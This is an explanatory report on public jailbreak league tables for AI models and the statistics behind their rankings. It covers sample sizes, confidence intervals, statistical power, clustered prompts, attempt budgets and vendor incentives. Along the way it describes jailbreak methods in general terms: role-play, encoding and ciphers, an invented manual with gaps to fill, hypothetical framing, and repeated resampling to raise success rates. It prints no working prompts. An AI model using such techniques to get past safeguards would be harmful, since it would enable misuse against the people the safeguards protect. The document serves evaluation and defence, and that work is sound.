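# Small-sample public jailbreak league tables and their effect on vendor incentives

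## What a jailbreak league table is and what it is accused of

A jailbreak league table is a public ranking of named AI models by how often, or how cheaply, attackers get past their safeguards. Nonprofits, security companies and benchmarking firms publish these tables, which rank models from vendors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Few buyers or officials can test a model's safeguards themselves, so the tables give them a way to compare models. They also give vendors a public score to improve. One complaint is that when the score is based on few requests, few kinds of attack or a single week of testing, a vendor can improve it without making the model much harder to misuse.

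### Safeguards, jailbreaks and attacks

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that a vendor puts around a model to stop misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Filters screen its inputs and outputs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley nonprofit FAR.AI, describes monitors as reading a model's reasoning before it answers. Vendors also filter training data and control who gets access to a model, measures that GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers but league tables mostly leave out.

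A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. A well-defended model will decline a plain request for, say, a phishing email, so the attacker disguises the request, perhaps as role-play or by encoding it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which the attacker shows the model an excerpt from an invented technical manual with passages missing and asks it to fill the gaps. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse on jailbreak prompts, a drop that a table built on plain requests would miss.

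Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the model. In a static attack, the attacker fixes the prompts in advance and sends them whatever the model answers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker reads the refusal, revises the prompt and tries again. Timm and colleagues call an attack "dynamic" if it searches against its target. Under their definition, a prompt that another AI model has rewritten once without seeing the target's reply is still static, and so is a scripted follow-up question. The distinction affects how to read any score because, as Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench*, attacks carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound on how badly a defence can fail.

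Some jailbreaks work on only one request. A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. Each test sets its own threshold for "most" (FAR.AI's is more than three quarters). Researchers have found universal jailbreaks for even the most advanced models, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

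### How a table is made

The tester takes a list of harmful requests, wraps each one in one or more attacks, and sends the resulting prompts to every model. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another AI model, then decides which responses count as successful attacks. The attack success rate is the share of requests, or of attempts, for which the judge decides the attack worked. The table ranks the models by that rate.

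Chao and colleagues write the attacker's task as a condition. Given a harmful goal G, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where LLM(P) is the model's response to the prompt. Success therefore depends on the judge as well as on the model.

Suppose a tester has three models, ten harmful requests and two static attacks, a role-play and an encoding trick. The tester tries each request once with each attack on every model, for a total of twenty attempts per model.

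| Model | Role-play works on | Encoding works on | Successful attempts | Requests broken by either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 requests | the same 2 requests | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| B | 3 requests | none | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| C | 6 requests | 5 requests, 4 of them the same | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

For the same set of responses, model B is the most resistant if the tester counts attempts, but model A is if the tester counts requests. Model C comes last either way.

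The attempt budget and the judge's strictness can also change how A and B rank. The attempt budget is how many tries an attack gets at each request before it counts as failed. A second try would probably raise all three rates, though not necessarily by the same amount. If the judge rated the answer in one of model B's three failures too vague to help anybody, A and B would tie at two each when counted by request.

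Judging is hard in practice. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges on 200 jailbreak prompts and responses that three experts had labelled. They found that Meta's Llama-3-70B judged effectively with a suitable prompt, but the smaller Llama-3-8B often returned refusals instead of judgements.

A model that refused everything would top a table that counted only harmful requests, so careful testers also check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The JailbreakBench set pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, it pairs a request for a fake-charity business plan with a request for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

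### Where the public requests came from

Most of the early tests drew on a few public sets of harmful requests. Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023, and Mazeika and colleagues published a competition set the same year and HarmBench in 2024. Chao and colleagues assembled the 100 requests of JailbreakBench in 2024, taking 18 from AdvBench and 27 from the competition set and HarmBench, and writing the other 55 themselves. They complained that many existing sets contained duplicates or requests that no model could fulfil. Because of this borrowing, the sets overlap, so a vendor that had prepared for one had partly prepared for the next.

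The JailbreakBench team also published successful attack prompts so that others could reproduce results, and suggested that developers might train models against them. Within two months of the preliminary release, outside researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using the material. Open publication was reasonable for a research tool, but it also gave companies access to the test material before their models were tested on it.

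Rankings of named commercial models came soon after. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested 24 prominent models on five public benchmarks, including HarmBench, because vendors were reporting results on narrow and idiosyncratic selections of tests. They cited Röttger and colleagues, who counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers and researchers had used only 12 of them on state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

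### The tables in use in late 2026

Four tables show the range of current practice. FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went live on 1 December 2026, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). On the same day, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). One of the index's five parts is a version of *FORTRESS*, a test that Knight, Deshpande and colleagues built from 1,010 expert-written prompts, 500 of them public. The fourth table, *LLM Security Rankings*, comes from 0DIN, a programme of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

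| Publisher | Models ranked | Items or attempts | Public or private | Unit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI (July 2026) | 4 | 1,500 combined attacks; several hundred thousand prompts | Technique types public, full transcripts private | Estimated dollars to find one universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan (December 2026) | 54 | Attacks drawn from contests with 8.5 million conversations | Private | Chance of a break within one attempt |
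| Artificial Analysis (December 2026) | 56 | Five evaluations, one of them based on a 1,010-prompt test | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Weighted mean of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered |
| 0DIN (September 2026) | 26 | 1,697 attack probes, not all run on every model | Partly public | Share of probes that succeed |

Even large testing operations can produce small samples, because a table can be small in requests, kinds of attack, models or dates. Cisco's 2025 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used fifty requests. FAR.AI sent hundreds of thousands of prompts, but it tested only four models with static attacks, and its ranking describes one week in July. Gray Swan's misuse scores cover 54 models but only two subject areas, chemical and biological weapons. The models in a table can also change quickly. Sixteen joined the monthly table of the security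 company F5 in August 2026, according to F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026).

### A large table with a moving roster

0DIN's ranking illustrates how a table with well over a thousand items can still shift for reasons unrelated to any model's safeguards. 0DIN is a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Researchers submit jailbreaks, 0DIN runs each one against every model in scope, and a submission earns a reward if at least one model scores 70% or higher on it. 0DIN then turns the attack into a probe, an automated test that it can run on any model, and repeats the tests in weekly sweeps. Because every probe came from an attack that worked on at least one model, the pool is a useful record of real attacks but not a random sample of them. Models that attract many bounty hunters will probably face more attacks suited to them.

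0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* list the most vulnerable model first. On 26 July 2026, that was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 864 successful attacks out of 1,385 probes (62%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was fourth, with 492. By 10 September, GPT-5.4 was first with the same result, 492 out of 1,385. The other four models in July's top five were missing from September's, although their July results would have kept all of them there. 0DIN must have removed or rescored them.

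The average moved as well. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time across 22 models in late July and 7.2% of the time across 26 models in September. A reader who saw only those two averages might conclude that AI models had become more than twice as resistant over the summer. Yet the one model in both top fives had not changed at all. (The roster was already moving in July: 0DIN listed 23 models on the 21st, with an average of 18.3%.)

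The models were also not all tested on the same probes. In July, GPT-5.6 ranked one place above GPT-5.4, though both had an attack success rate that rounded to 36%. GPT-5.6 was tested on all 1,697 probes and GPT-5.4 on only 1,385. Before rounding, the rates were 36.4% and 35.5%, a difference of about a dozen probes on the shorter test. If attacks succeeded on just over 40% of the 312 extra probes, GPT-5.6 did no worse than GPT-5.4 on the probes they shared, and their order came from the difference in the tests.

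Pages for single models can also give more than one success rate. 0DIN's *Claude 4.6 Opus* lists an average success rate of 5.47% and an "ASR score" of 8.5%, and someone quoting the model's rate could pick either. The first figure is close to the number of successful probes divided by the total number of probes over 32 scans.

The ranking still has some value when scores are far apart. Llama 4 Scout's 62% in July was far above GPT-5.4's 36% on an equal number of probes, and no plausible dispute over a dozen probes would close that gap. The problems arise when comparing models ranked next to each other, or results over time.

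### The argument against fragile tables

A fragile order is a problem of measurement. The argument about incentives goes further, and it needs five premises:

1. The order of the models is partly a product of chance or mismeasurement.
2. Vendors gain from a better place.
3. Vendors can learn what the test contains.
4. Raising the score is cheaper than raising the model's resistance.
5. Readers of the table cannot tell the difference.

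If all five hold, vendors have reason to patch to the test, which means changing a product so that it scores better on the known test without a matching gain outside it. The most likely form is a narrow fix, a defence that stops particular known attacks but not close variants, or that covers one subject area but not others.

The first premise has some support beyond 0DIN. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, reports that single-message tests and longer-conversation tests rank the same commercial models differently. When a small change in score is enough to pass a rival, a quick fix looks attractive. But if the order is mostly noise, a sensible vendor might learn to ignore the table, which then would not distort its incentives.

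On the second premise, the publishers certainly intend a good ranking to have commercial value. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help decision-makers choose models, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could write its minimum standard into procurement rules. These intentions do not show that any vendor has gained or lost a customer because of a ranking.

How much vendors can learn about the test varies from table to table. Gray Swan keeps its items private. 0DIN publishes an index of disclosed jailbreaks and offers a free scanner with 179 probes, and Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* explains that the scoring library is also open source. A vendor could therefore run and score part of the test itself. Even private items have to be sent to the model, and for a closed model they usually pass through the vendor's own servers.

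The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Timm and colleagues offer slight support for it. They adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected vendors to have patched exact prompts that circulate widely. In their account, the underlying mechanism carries over to a fresh prompt. This is a working assumption of experienced testers, not a measurement, but it describes the narrow fix almost exactly.

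The fifth premise is the easiest to believe, at least for readers who see only the headline figure. A vendor can lower the attack success rate by blocking forty known prompts or by making the model harder to fool, and the figure looks the same either way. Telling the two apart takes a second test with attacks the vendor has not seen.

### The rival view

FAR.AI launched its table on the opposite theory. It says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other vendors already run defences against each class in their products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." On this view, vendors with weak security lack a reason to adopt the defences their competitors have already built, and public comparison gives them one by shaming them.

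There is evidence that vendors can build real resistance to jailbreaks by investing in it. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could break every system it tried. The time it took varied enormously, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's general capability explained under a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits the gains to engineering investment. The findings don't show whether a league table ever led a vendor to make that investment.

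Both views depend on vendors caring about their place in the table. They differ on what a vendor does next, and so on the fourth premise. If proven defences are ready to adopt, vendors may naturally raise their scores by making real improvements. But by FAR.AI's own account, the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and blocking a list of known prompts surely takes less.

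Both could also be right about different parts of the same table. A vendor far down the ranking has large, well-understood gaps, and closing them would raise its score and help its users. A vendor near the top, a point or two from its neighbours, has already closed those gaps, so its easiest remaining gains are more likely to come from tuning to the details of the test.

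## What fifty prompts can show about rank

On 31 January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a jailbreak test of six models, including DeepSeek R1, released earlier that month. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran one automatic attack algorithm on them. They counted successes by request, not by attempt. They used software to detect refusals and had people check the apparent jailbreaks. They set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0 to make the results reproducible. The whole test cost less than $50.

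The algorithm found a jailbreak for all 50 requests on DeepSeek R1. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the other five models, of which OpenAI's o1 had the lowest attack success rate, at 26%. Most of the coverage was about DeepSeek's score. Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but it used a single algorithm to attack the model with 50 harmful requests. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* called R1 the least secure mainstream model tested this way so far. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* also led with R1's failure to block any of the 50 requests, but added that Meta's Llama 3.1 had done almost as badly, with a 96% attack success rate.

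Some outlets misreported the other scores. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, which fits SecurityWeek's range. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives it 26%, the same as o1, and gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 64%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* mixes up two model names and attributes a score of 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro". By elimination, that score belongs to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

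Neither Cisco's text nor the articles in Fortune, Gizmodo, Futurism (Tangermann's) and SecurityWeek gave a margin of error. Whether one was needed depends on the claim. Fifty requests support a claim about R1's level of resistance, such as "R1 is very easy to jailbreak", much better than a claim about its rank, such as "R1 is the least secure".

### The margin of error on fifty requests

A buyer presumably cares about harmful requests in general, so the fifty prompts matter only as a sample. A different random fifty would have produced somewhat different scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different occasions. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the prediction noise but none of the data noise. In Wang's example, two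 models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second is not reliably better, because a new set of 100 questions would typically change either score by about five.

Lowering the temperature can make the sample less informative. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a model whose chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above one half and always fails on the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the same questions cannot reduce it.

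A confidence interval expresses data noise as a range. If a tester repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh requests, 95% intervals should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For pass-or-fail results, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Claude, p is 0.36 and n is 50, which gives an interval from 24% to 50%, centred on 37%. The table applies the same formula to all six models, using counts calculated from the percentages.

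| Model | Requests broken | Attack success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 of 50 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1 | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16–40% |

Sampling luck cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, because the lowest plausible rate for DeepSeek R1 is 93% and the highest for o1 is 40%. But the intervals for DeepSeek and Llama overlap heavily, and Gizmodo called DeepSeek "least secure" based on a difference of two requests out of fifty. The intervals for Claude and o1 also overlap heavily.

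Comparing intervals by eye is only a rough guide. A more direct test is to calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally resistant. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is about 0.5 for DeepSeek and Llama and about 0.28 for Claude and o1, so neither gap is close to significant. For GPT-4o and Gemini it is about 0.01, so that gap is significant even though their intervals overlap slightly.

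The near-tie at the top also counts against Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have compromised its safeguards. Llama 3.1 did about as badly, and it came from one of the rivals that Cisco described as spending far more than DeepSeek.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Many published error bars use a simpler formula, which assumes that the observed rate varies around the true one in a bell-shaped curve:

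p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For DeepSeek, p is 1, so the term under the square root is zero and both ends of the interval are 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that fifty requests are enough to establish that the attack never fails. For Llama, the formula gives an interval of 91% to 101%, whose upper end is impossible because a rate can't exceed 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, work out when the second problem arises. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) With fifty items, the problem affects any score below about 7% or above about 93%. They also simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 items, CLT-based intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well at every test size, as did Bayesian intervals,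 which start from a prior assumption about the rate and update it with the results. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals for the same reason.

Another popular method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the results and measures how much the score varies. It doesn't help here, because resampling from fifty successes always gives fifty successes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

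Extreme scores matter because vendors want to advertise them. Suppose a model blocks all fifty requests and its vendor announces a 0% attack success rate. If the true rate were 6%, the model would still block all fifty with probability 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. That is just below the usual 5% significance threshold, so a perfect score is compatible with any true rate up to nearly 6%, or about one harmful request in 17.

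### How many requests it takes to separate neighbours

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose the true rates for o1 and Claude are exactly the 26% and 36% that Cisco observed, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For independent samples, the number of requests needed for each model is roughly

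n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 332, and a slightly more exact version gives 335. That is most of HarmBench. With fifty requests, the power is only about 19%, so four times out of five the test would miss a real ten-point difference.

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. Miller estimates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,000 questions, even with a more efficient method that compares models question by question. In a later Cisco comparison of 15 models, Conley and Chang report single-message success rates of 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% for GPT-5.4. By the formula above, distinguishing those two rates would take about 12,500 independent prompts per model.

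A short sample can also put two models in the wrong order. If attacks succeed on model A 35% of the time and on model B 30% of the time, B is more resistant. But with fifty requests each, A will finish ahead of B about 26% of the time and tie with it another 7%. With 500 requests each, the chance that A ties or wins falls from about one in three to about one in twenty.

A vendor that spends months reducing its model's true jailbreak rate from 35% to 30% has about a one in three chance of seeing no improvement the next time the model is tested on fifty fresh requests. This noise makes honest work a less reliable way to move up the table, though it does not by itself push vendors to patch only what the test covers.

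Testers can do these calculations before they start. Timm and colleagues do so for part of FAR.AI's leaderboard, using a power calculation to decide how many requests they need to confirm a universal jailbreak.

### Comparing models request by request

The calculations so far treat each model's results as a separate sample. If every model faced the same requests, as seems likely in Cisco's test, a paired test can do better. Some requests are easy to get through on any model and others are hard on all of them. Comparing two models on each request cancels out much of that shared difficulty. In symbols, the variance of the difference between models A and B is

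Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how far the same requests are hard for both models. The higher it is, the less noise there is in the comparison. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For models that score around 50%, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 12 points and a paired one about 8. Averaging many answers to each question lets the paired comparison detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

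When results are pass or fail, a paired test compares two models using only the requests on which their results differed. Cisco's published totals show that attacks succeeded on 18 requests for Claude and 13 for o1, but not how many of those requests were the same.

The failure totals still limit what an exact paired test could show. In the case most favourable to o1, all 13 of its failures are among Claude's 18, so the models differ on five requests, all in o1's favour. If each model were equally likely to do better on each of those requests, the probability of all five favouring the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. In the least favourable case, the two sets of failures don't overlap, and the p-value is about 0.47. The test result would therefore fall between just missing the usual 0.05 threshold and providing no evidence of a difference.

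The totals are enough for a paired comparison of DeepSeek and Llama. DeepSeek failed on every request, so the two models differ only on the two requests that Llama blocked, and the p-value is 0.5. When only totals are available for other pairs, Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing the models as independent samples, which loses the extra precision of pairing. A publisher could easily avoid this loss by releasing a grid with one row per request and one column per model. Labeling the rows with numbers instead of text would keep the requests private.

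Repeating each request also helps, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference a paired test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, a fifty-request test would go from about 26 points to 15. Even unlimited repetition would leave it at 13, and only adding requests would lower it further.

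### When a table has many models

Each comparison between two models risks a false positive, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, while 56 models, the size of Artificial Analysis's table, make 1,540. If all 56 were equally resistant, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 77 "significant" differences.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran 250 prompts on each of seven small open models and found that 14 of the 21 pairs of models differed significantly, but they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. Applied to their published totals, it leaves nine significant pairs. Six of these involve Mistral-7B, whose jailbreak success rate was about twice that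 of the next model.

The same Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for Cisco's 15 pairs to 0.0033. Nine pairs still pass, including DeepSeek against Gemini and Gemini against o1, but no pair of neighbours in the table does. Even the gaps of 22 points between GPT-4o and Gemini and 28 between Gemini and Claude fall just short. The corrected threshold is probably too strict. Arawjo points out that the correction is a poor fit when models share test items, because their results are then strongly dependent. A paired test on the request-level grid might well confirm both gaps.

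Arawjo's software reports results in rank bands, which group models that the data cannot separate. Bands are less misleading than numbering the models from first to last, which puts one on top even when all are equally resistant. If six equally resistant models each had a true rate of 30% and were each tested on their own random fifty requests, the best and worst scores would differ by about 16 points on average. The vendor in last place would have no particular weakness to fix, and might well move up in the next edition without changing anything.

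### A thousand prompts from five templates

These calculations assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence, which isn't true in many jailbreak tests. A tester may take 200 harmful requests, put each one into five different attack templates in turn, and report a thousand prompts. If a model has learned to recognise one of the templates, it will probably refuse most of the 200 prompts that use it. Statisticians call each such group of related prompts a cluster.

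Miller gives a correction that widens the margin of error according to how closely the results within each cluster agree. It tripled the margin on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions, each given in ten languages.

For clusters of equal size, the correction amounts to replacing the number of prompts with an effective number:

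effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With a thousand prompts in five clusters of 200, even a weak correlation of 0.1 gives 1,000 ÷ 20.9, or about 48. The thousand-prompt test is then about as informative as fifty independent prompts.

Niloy and Rahaman's results show how strong the clustering can be. They used five families of attack with fifty prompts each. On Llama-3-8B, direct requests succeeded 0% of the time, role-play 2%, instructions to override the safeguards 2%, hypothetical framing 18% and disguised text, such as ciphers, 64%. The overall rate was 17.2%. If the 250 prompts were independent, the standard error, a basic measure of sampling noise, would be about 2.4 points. If the five families stand for attacks in general, it is about 12 points. Another tester with five other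 families could easily get a very different overall rate. (Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula gives unreliable intervals in small samples, so with five clusters the 12 is itself a rough figure.)

The right error figure depends on the claim. The smaller figure is fair for a claim about those five families only, because the tester has covered all of them. But most readers of a league table want to know how a model stands up to attackers, who are free to choose a sixth family, so the larger figure is more appropriate for them.

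Cisco's test had fifty requests but only one attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that even a single attack is a family of attacks, because its success rate varies substantially with settings such as the number of conversation rounds, and that testers should report results across many settings. The Wilson intervals in the table above apply only to Cisco's algorithm as Cisco configured it. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of attack, which nobody can estimate from a single attack.

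### Is two hundred enough?

Jailbreak studies often use fifty requests. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak methods and the data behind them. At least seven of the studies used a fifty-request subset of AdvBench. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) also used fifty AdvBench requests to compare eight attacks, and states that it does not claim the differences are statistically significant. Such caution is unusual. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks in which only 16% reported any statistics.

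Huang and colleagues checked whether the 200 harmful questions in their benchmark were enough. They used the bootstrap to simulate tests of between 10 and 200 questions, redrawing the sample 1,000 times at each size, and measured the width of the 95% interval. The width fell steeply up to about 100 questions and more slowly after that, averaging 6.21 percentage points at 200. They concluded that 200 was a good balance between precision and cost, since the gaps between attack methods typically exceed 10 points.

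The flattening curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so adding questions to any test brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 questions to 100 makes the interval about 68% narrower, but going from 100 to 200 makes it only about 29% narrower. The curve would have much the same shape whether the differences of interest were 20 points or 2.

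Often, 6.21 points is not narrow enough to rank neighbouring methods. In GuidedBench's results, ten attack methods have average success rates from 0.35% to 29.45%, and no two neighbours are more than 6.5 points apart. DeepInception and GCG, in the middle of the list, differ by 0.11 points. Gaps of 10 points occur only between methods further apart in the ranking.

The figure also doesn't transfer directly to a league table of models, because GuidedBench ranks attacks and gives partial credit. A response with two of four harmful details scores a half. Partial scores usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores, and scores also vary less when success rates are close to zero, as they often are in GuidedBench. A pass-or-fail test of a model with a 30% success rate would have an interval about 13 points wide at 200 requests, twice GuidedBench's average. A larger sample would narrow the interval,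 but it wouldn't correct a lenient judge or an unequal attempt budget.

### When a coarse verdict is enough

A buyer could fairly reply that the order of models with similar scores matters only to vendors. Anyone considering DeepSeek R1 for a public chatbot in early 2025 needed to know whether its built-in safeguards would stop a determined user, and Cisco's fifty requests were enough to show that they wouldn't. CX Today's *Cisco researchers shred DeepSeek blast its safety and security* gave a roughly accurate summary of the results, in which DeepSeek was not much worse than Llama and GPT-4o but well behind the others. FAR.AI later reached a similar conclusion about a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using other attacks. Pelrine reports success rates of 98% to 100% in *Security Stress Test*.

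Fifty prompts are enough for a decision when the buyer's cut-off lies well outside the model's interval. A buyer who would reject any model that Cisco's algorithm could break more than half the time could reject DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4o and accept o1. Gemini and Claude would need more testing, because Gemini's interval begins almost exactly at 50% and Claude's ends there.

It is also much easier to show that a model is weak than that it is strong. If an attack succeeds on all fifty prompts, its success rate is very high, and an attacker needs only one such attack. If the model refuses all fifty, the attack's true success rate could still be nearly 6%, and the result reveals little about other attacks. Showing that a single attack's rate is below 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row. A clean result on fifty prompts therefore offers little reassurance about requests where one success could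 do serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon.

A small test still gives some guidance about models ranked next to each other. There is about an 86% probability that o1 was more resistant than Claude to Cisco's attack, using the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend and assuming no prior knowledge of either model. That is a sensible reason to prefer o1 if everything else is equal, but it doesn't justify paying much more for o1 or adopting a rule that contracts go to the top-ranked model, which would have favoured o1 over Claude because of a difference of five requests.

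## When two success rates cannot be compared

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't make two success rates comparable if the tests measured different things. If one tester gives the attacker a single try at each request and another gives a hundred, their success rates will still differ however many requests they use.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when attack success rates can support a claim that one model is safer than another. (All six authors work at Microsoft, itself an AI company, though their examples come from academic studies.) They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which depends on a threat model with three parts:

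- the success criteria, which define the responses that count as harmful
- the distribution of requests that attackers might make
- the conditions of the attack, such as the number of tries and the attacker's access to the model

A comparison of two success rates has to meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities would be worth comparing even if the testers had measured them perfectly. Measurement validity means that the measured rates accurately estimate those quantities.

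Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate coherence with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. With enough patients, researchers could conclude that the new treatment improves three-year survival. If the 65% were a two-year rate, they could conclude very little from the comparison, however many patients they enrolled. To extend the analogy, a trial would lack validity if one hospital missed more deaths than the other. Even a sound comparison of survival leaves out side effects, much as an attack success rate leaves out over-refusal.

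### How the attempt budget changes a score

The paper's main example of incoherence is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established one. The new attack produced 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established attack produced one response per request.

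If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 392. The reported rate is far higher with more tries, even though the attack is no better on any single try.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the rate rose with temperature when they counted a request as broken if any of its 49 responses succeeded. Higher temperatures gave many requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, and small chances add up over 49 tries.

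They also tested Llama 2 7B on 160 requests without using a jailbreak. Repeating each request 50 times at a high temperature produced at least one success for 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods with a similar budget, the best method reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but simple repetition did about as well as some elaborate attacks.

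The number of tries allowed per request can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each try of an attack has a 1% chance of success on every request to model X. On model Y, each try has a 20% chance on one request in ten and no chance on the rest. With one try per request, X scores 1% and Y scores 2%, so X looks more resistant. With 90 tries, X scores 60% and Y scores 10%. The one-try score is more relevant to casual misuse, and the 90-try score to a determined attacker.

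*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind between two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. One attack randomly changed letters and capitalisation, while the other used a trained model to write text to add to the request. The random changes worked less often on the first try but had overtaken the trained model by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 93% of 159 requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

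A tester can't reliably work out the 1,000-try rate by putting measured success rates into the formula above. When Feng and colleagues did so for the random changes, using 100 tries per request, they got 77% instead of 93%. If a request has a 0.5% chance of success per try, there is a 61% chance that all 100 tries will fail. The formula then gives a 0% chance of success in 1,000 tries, although the actual chance is 99%.

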